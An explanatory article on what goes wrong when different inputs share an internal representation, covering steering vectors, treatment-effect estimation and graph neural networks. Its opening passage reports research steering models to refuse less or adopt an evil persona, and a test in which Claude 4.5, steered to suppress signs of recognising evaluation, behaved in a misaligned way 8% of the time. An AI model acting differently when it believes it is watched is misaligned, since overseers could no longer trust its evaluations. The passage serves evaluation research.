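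Adding a steering vector v turns the state r(s) of one prompt into the state r(s′) of another only if v equals r(s′) − r(s). There are only finitely many such differences, so a random v drawn from a continuous distribution will almost surely not turn any prompt's state into that of another.

A difference of means is harder to handle because it comes from the model's own states. If each average contained one prompt, the vector would be r(a) − r(b), and adding it to r(b) would give exactly r(a), the state that prompt a produces. The theorem therefore requires at least two prompts in each average. Its proof follows the one for injectivity, with a steered state replacing one of the two prompts' states. Someone could still choose a vector that produces a match at one position, but the states at the next position would almost surely differ.

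The researchers steered three models with up to about a billion parameters to refuse less or to adopt an evil persona. The SipIt algorithm recovered every prompt from its unsteered states, but with steered states it found no match even for the first token. The closest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, which led to ordinary behaviour when the researchers ran it without steering. SipIt searches only for prompts of the same length as the original, so it could not rule out a longer or shorter match.

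These results matter when researchers use steering to predict how a model will respond to prompts. The paper cites tests by Anthropic in which Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses under standard conditions. When researchers steered the model to suppress its internal signs of recognising a test, it showed misaligned behaviour 8% of the time in one trial. This shows how the steered model behaves, but not that there is a prompt that would produce the same behaviour.

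The theorem rules out a prompt that produces exactly the same internal state as steering, but a prompt could still produce the same behaviour, because many different states can lead to the same words. The theorem also applies to vectors too small to matter. Adding a random vector with a length of one billionth would almost surely produce a state that no prompt can reach, yet the model would behave almost exactly as before. Whether steered behaviour is informative about prompts depends on how close the steered states are to those that prompts produce, and on whether the model behaves similarly in both. The paper leaves near matches between states to future work. Its proof does not cover rounded states, although a test on a 4-bit model gave similar results.

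The paper therefore recommends reporting the effects of steering and of prompts separately. Steering is direct evidence of what someone with access to a model's internals could make it do. If people can reach a model only through text, researchers still need to find a prompt that produces the behaviour.

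## What goes wrong in causal estimates and graph networks when inputs share a representation?

For an interpretability researcher, a collision rules out some explanations of a network. In other fields, it can make the network's answer wrong, so researchers explicitly list distinct representations as a condition of their methods. Two such fields are estimating treatment effects from patient records and designing graph networks, which process data such as molecules and social networks.

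### How merging creates a false effect

Researchers often have to judge a treatment from the records of past patients. Each record shows how a patient did with the treatment or without it, never both, so researchers must compare different patients. The comparison misleads if some factor, called a confounder, affects both who gets the treatment and how well patients do. For example, *Estimating individual treatment effect* (Shalit, Johansson and Sontag, 2016) mentions that richer patients may find some medications easier to afford. If they are also healthier to begin with, the medication will look better than it is.

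The usual remedy is to compare only patients who are alike in the factors that matter. Since a patient's record can have thousands of entries, many researchers first train a network to compress it into a short representation, then compare patients by their representations.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 patients, and the treatment has no effect in either. Everyone in group A has an outcome of 10, and doctors treat 80 of them. Everyone in group B has an outcome of 0, and doctors treat 20 of them. If the network gives both groups the same representation, the 100 treated patients average 8 and the 100 untreated patients average 2. The treatment then seems to raise the outcome by 6, and collecting data on more patients would not correct this error.

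In general, if two equal groups have outcomes that differ by D, and doctors treat a share p of one and q of the other, merging them creates a false effect of

D(p − q) / ((p + q)(2 − p − q)).

The bias is zero if D = 0 or p = q, so merging the groups causes bias only if they differ in both outcome and chance of treatment.

In *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation*, Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) named this problem, in which the network discards a recorded confounder. The problem also occurs outside medicine. In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) show that recommender systems can create the same bias by ignoring recorded features, for instance when engineers split a system into modules.

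### What a representation can safely discard

A representation does not have to keep every patient distinct. It can discard noise and anything that affects the choice of treatment but has no other link to the outcome, such as which doctor was on duty.

When a representation discards a variable that affects the outcome but not who gets treated, the estimated effect is less specific but usually not biased. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and doctors treat half of each. The treatment raises the outcome from 10 to 14 in group A and leaves it at 0 in group B. If the representation merges the groups, treated patients average 7 and untreated patients average 5. The estimated effect of 2 is the correct average for all patients, but the actual effect is 4 in group A and 0 in group B.

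Cao (2026), in *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough*, gives two conditions, either of which is enough for a correct average treatment effect. The first is that, among patients with the same representation, the chance of treatment doesn't depend on the rest of the record. The second is that, among those patients, the expected outcomes with and without treatment don't depend on the rest of the record. Representing each patient only by their chance of treatment meets the first condition, even though it merges many different patients.

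### Why earlier theory required invertibility

Shalit and colleagues assumed that the representation is one-to-one, which rules out collisions altogether. They proved that the average squared error of the estimated effects is at most

2(ε₀ + ε₁ + B·d − 2σ²).

Here ε₀ and ε₁ are the errors in predicting the outcomes of untreated and treated patients, d is the distance between the two groups' distributions in the representation, σ² is the noise in the outcomes, and B is a constant that depends on the representation and the predictions.

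The example shows why the assumption matters. Merging the groups makes the two distributions identical, so d = 0. The best predictions are then 8 and 2, each with a squared error of 16. Someone who saw only the merged representation would mistake this error for noise and set σ² to 16. The bound would be zero, although the estimate is off by 6.

The bound suggests training a network to predict outcomes well while keeping d small, which researchers call balancing. But the network can also make d small by merging different patients into the same representation. *Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities* (Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the balance term has enough weight, the best representation gives every patient the same value. The estimate is then the plain difference in averages, which is 6 in the example.

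A one-to-one representation can still look more balanced than it is. If group A has the value 1 and group B the value 0, the Wasserstein distance, a common choice for d, is 0.6. Moving group A to 0.001 reduces the distance to 0.0006 without a collision, but a later model may then treat the groups as one. *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* (2020) notes that an invertible map can reduce the influence of part of the data in this way. Shalit and colleagues' constant B can grow to compensate, but a training objective with a fixed weight on d does not account for this.

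Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, found the same weakness in methods for using a classifier in a new setting. In one of their examples, each input has two features, and the label depends only on the sign of the second. The features always have opposite signs in the training data and the same sign in the new setting. A representation that keeps only one feature, whichever it is, allows perfect predictions in training and has the same distribution in both settings. But in the new setting, a classifier trained on the first feature is always wrong, while one trained on the second is always right.

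No check on the available data can distinguish these two representations. Johansson and colleagues therefore added a term for lost information to their error bound, which cannot be measured but is zero if the representation is invertible. They also call invertibility a strong restriction, because an invertible map cannot make the two settings overlap more than they already do.

Zhang, Bellot and van der Schaar also argued for invertible representations in *Learning Overlapping Representations for the Estimation of Individualized Treatment Effects* (2020). But of the 19 methods for treatment effects that Melnychuk and colleagues list in their 2023 paper, only two try to ensure invertibility.

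### Putting bounds on the bias

Melnychuk and colleagues (2023) allow for a representation that loses confounders and calculate how much harm the loss could do. Their method compares each patient's odds of treatment given the full record with the odds given only the representation. The largest factor by which the two differ is called Γ. In the example, the odds are 4 to 1 in group A and 1 to 4 in group B, but 1 to 1 once the representation merges the groups, so Γ is 4.

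The method then reweights the outcomes as far as Γ allows. To get the lowest possible average with treatment, it weights the lowest fifth of the treated patients' outcomes by 2.5 and the rest by 0.625. The lowest fifth are all zeros, so the result is 0.625 × 0.8 × 10 = 5. The highest possible average is 8.75. Without treatment, the average can be anywhere from 1.25 to 5. The effect therefore lies between 0 and 7.5. This range includes the true value, and a doctor who saw it would know not to rely on the estimate of 6.

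These bounds can be wider than necessary, because Γ also grows when the representation loses something that affects only the choice of treatment.

Melnychuk and colleagues tested the bounds by using them to decide whom to treat, and deferred the decision when the range included zero. On simulated patients described by two numbers, a basic network made the wrong decision 30.8% of the time with a one-number representation and 9.8% with a two-number one. With the bounds, the error rates fell to 17.9% and 6.1%, but these exclude the deferred cases, so part of the improvement comes from skipping hard decisions.

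The same experiments show that balancing can increase errors. On a dataset built from handwritten digits, the basic network was wrong about 11% of the time, while versions with strong Wasserstein balancing were wrong 25–32% of the time. On data from the Infant Health and Development Program, though, the same kind of balancing reduced errors from about 3% to 2%. The 2025 paper suggests that balancing squeezes together the representations of patients for whom one treatment choice is rare, which does little harm if the treatment effect varies little among them. Of the paper's datasets, only the infant health data plausibly meet this condition.

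### Correcting with the full record

The 2025 paper also proposes a way to use a compressed representation without the bias it introduces. A first stage estimates outcomes and the probability of treatment from the full record. Only the final model, which predicts the treatment effect, is limited to the representation.

In the example, we can correct the merged averages by weighting each patient by one over their chance of receiving the treatment they got. The 80 treated patients in group A each get a weight of 1/0.8, and the 20 in group B each get 1/0.2, so both groups count equally and the treated average becomes 5. The untreated average also becomes 5, and the false effect disappears. The paper's methods combine such weights with predicted outcomes, but they still cannot recover differences in effect between merged patients.

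Compression can be useful when the bias is under control. On 77 benchmark datasets, this correction gave better effect estimates than a basic network in 67–69% of runs when the final model used the learned representation, but in less than 20% when it used the original data. Invertible representations would also avoid the bias, but would lose the benefit of fewer dimensions.

### Good reconstruction is not enough

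Cao proves that no training objective based on the original records alone, such as how well the representation reproduces them, can guarantee an unbiased estimate unless the representation keeps everything. The same records could come from a world where a discarded detail affects nothing or from one where it affects both treatment and outcome, and the objective has the same value in both.

A low reconstruction error does not limit the bias either. If the network drops a diagnosis that few patients have, the error rises only slightly, but that diagnosis may strongly affect both treatment and outcome.

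Cao simulated this with a diagnosis that 10% of patients had, and estimated how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate change, such as early weight loss. With a representation trained for reconstruction, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 37.5% of simulations with 1,000 patients. With 3,000 patients, that share fell to 1.5% because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. Adding the diagnosis and two laboratory values back unchanged raised it to 96.5%.

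The estimate of the total treatment effect was almost unbiased in the same simulations, off by 0.004 compared with 0.186 for the indirect effect, so a representation can be good enough for estimating one causal effect but not another.

Cao suggests checking whether adding the original record to the representation improves predictions of treatment and outcome. This test detected the problem in every simulation, but passing it does not prove that the representation is sufficient. The encoder may also have left a faint trace of the diagnosis in the representation, but the regressions used for the estimate could not use it well enough to remove the bias.

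### How graph networks merge neighbourhoods

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds. In a message-passing graph network, each node starts with some features. At every layer, it combines its neighbours' features and uses the result to update its own. Neighbours have no natural order, so the network has to treat them as a multiset, a collection in which order does not matter but repeats count.

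Suppose one node's neighbours have the features {a, b} and another's have {a, a, b, b}. If a = 1 and b = 3, both neighbourhoods have an average of 2 and a maximum of 3, so a network that uses either cannot tell them apart. Their sums differ, at 4 and 8. Transforming each feature first doesn't help the average or the maximum, because the average depends only on the proportions of the values and the maximum only on which values occur, and both still match after the transformation.

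A plain sum can also merge neighbourhoods, since {1, 3} and {2, 2} both add up to 4. But Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) prove in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* that some transformation, applied to each feature before summing, gives every multiset its own sum if the possible features can be listed one by one and the number of neighbours is limited. With whole-number labels and fewer than ten neighbours, replacing each label x with 10ˣ works. Each digit of the sum then counts the neighbours with one label, so {1, 3} becomes 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 and {2, 2} becomes 100 + 100 = 200.

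### The Weisfeiler–Leman limit

The Weisfeiler–Leman test checks whether two graphs have the same structure. It repeatedly gives each node a new label based on its current label and the multiset of its neighbours' labels. If the two graphs ever have different collections of labels, their structures differ.

Xu and colleagues prove that no message-passing network can distinguish two graphs that this test cannot. Nodes with the same label have matching neighbourhoods at every step, so the network computes the same features for them. Conversely, a network with enough layers can distinguish every pair of graphs that the test can if three operations are injective: combining the neighbours, updating each node, and combining all the nodes into one graph representation.

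Even such a network gives some different graphs the same representation. In a ring of six identical nodes and in two separate triangles, every node has two identical neighbours, so all the labels stay identical and the test cannot tell the two graphs apart. According to *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023), this is rarely a problem in common benchmarks, where the test can distinguish most graphs.

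Xu and colleagues built a network that meets the conditions, the graph isomorphism network (GIN). It updates the features h of a node v by

h(v) ← MLP((1 + ε)·h(v) + sum of h(u) over all neighbours u),

where the MLP is a small neural network. The number ε keeps a node's own features separate from those of its neighbours. Without it, a node a with the neighbour b would get the same sum as a node b with the neighbour a.

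They compared sums, averages and maximums on nine datasets. The clearest difference was on two sets of Reddit discussions where every node started with the same feature. The table shows the accuracy on new graphs.

| Method | Reddit, 2 classes | Reddit, 5 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum (GIN with ε = 0) | 92.4% | 57.5% |
| Average | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| Average, with each node's number of neighbours as a feature | 71.2% | 41.3% |

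If all features are equal, their averages are equal too, and the network can do no better than random guessing. On the other datasets, the methods differed by only a few percentage points, and averaging did slightly better than GIN on one of them.

For the Reddit graphs, even GIN averaged over all nodes in its last step, because this gave better test accuracy. Averaging does not meet the theorem's condition on that step, but GIN still did well, presumably because the proportions of different kinds of node were enough to tell the classes apart.

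### Distinct features that are too close

Xu and colleagues left open how close together the features of different graphs may be. For example, a network could turn each neighbour's label x, from 1 to 20, into 10ˣ and add the results. But a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds 10²⁰ + 10 to the same value as 10²⁰, so it can't distinguish a node with neighbours labelled 1 and 20 from a node whose only neighbour is labelled 20.

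*Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (2023) tested graph networks with smooth activation functions on 600 graphs. The networks separated all the nodes that the Weisfeiler–Leman test separates, even when each node's feature was a single number. The features of different nodes were typically about 0.1 apart, but the closest were about 10⁻⁷ apart, roughly the spacing of 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1.

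Continuous features make the problem worse. If we square each feature before adding, the neighbourhoods {5 − t, 5 + t} and {5, 5} have sums of 50 + 2t² and 50. With t = 0.01, each neighbour moves by 0.01, but the sums differ by only 0.0002. For any smooth transformation, the difference shrinks at least as fast as t², so the ratio of output distance to input distance has no positive lower bound. A ReLU network is a straight line around almost every point, so the two sums are usually exactly equal for small enough t. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) reports that with continuous features, injectivity requires combining neighbours in several ways at once.

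Exact injectivity nevertheless doesn't reliably predict which network separates inputs better in practice. *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks* (2024) notes that sums of ReLU networks are never injective on continuous features, but wide ones preserved distances at least as well as injective smooth networks did.

### Combining neighbours without losing distance

Sverdlov, Dym and colleagues designed a bi-Lipschitz graph network in *FSW-GNN* (2024), so the distance between two graphs' outputs is always at least a fixed positive multiple of the distance between the graphs. In *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026), Sverdlov describes this as a step beyond the usual results, which cover only whether two graphs can be distinguished.

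The network replaces the sum with a calculation based on sorting:

1. It projects the neighbours' features onto a direction, which gives one number per neighbour, and sorts these numbers.
2. It turns the sorted list into a step function Q on the interval from 0 to 1, with an equal share for each neighbour.
3. For a chosen frequency ξ, it computes 2(1 + ξ) ∫ Q(s) cos(2πξs) ds.

It repeats this for many directions and frequencies and adds the number of neighbours as a final entry. This count distinguishes {a, b} from {a, a, b, b}, which have the same step function. For {5 − t, 5 + t} and {5, 5}, the results at a frequency of ½ differ by about 1.9t. When t = 0.01, the difference is 0.019, about 100 times the difference between the sums of squares.

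Sverdlov and colleagues define the bi-Lipschitz property for whole graphs using distances that are zero exactly when the Weisfeiler–Leman test cannot tell the graphs apart. They prove that the network has this property for almost all parameter settings if the graphs have a limited number of nodes, the input features lie in a closed, bounded region, and the network has enough layers and enough numbers per node. The proof does not give the size of the lower bound, which may shrink as layers are added.

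The network did best on artificial tasks in which information has to travel between distant nodes. On three kinds of graph, it was the only method tested that was always right at every distance up to 15 steps, though its accuracy fell beyond 20. It beat the three other message-passing networks on six of nine standard node-classification datasets, but was below the best published results on all nine. Most of those results came from more powerful models that need more computation. The network is somewhat slower than standard graph networks.

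These results do not show that the bi-Lipschitz property alone made the difference. The same proof covers SortMPNN, an earlier network that also sorts the neighbours' features, but in another long-range task SortMPNN failed at a distance of 8 steps, where the new network was still always right. Both networks have a positive lower bound, so the size of that bound may matter, and so may other differences in their designs.
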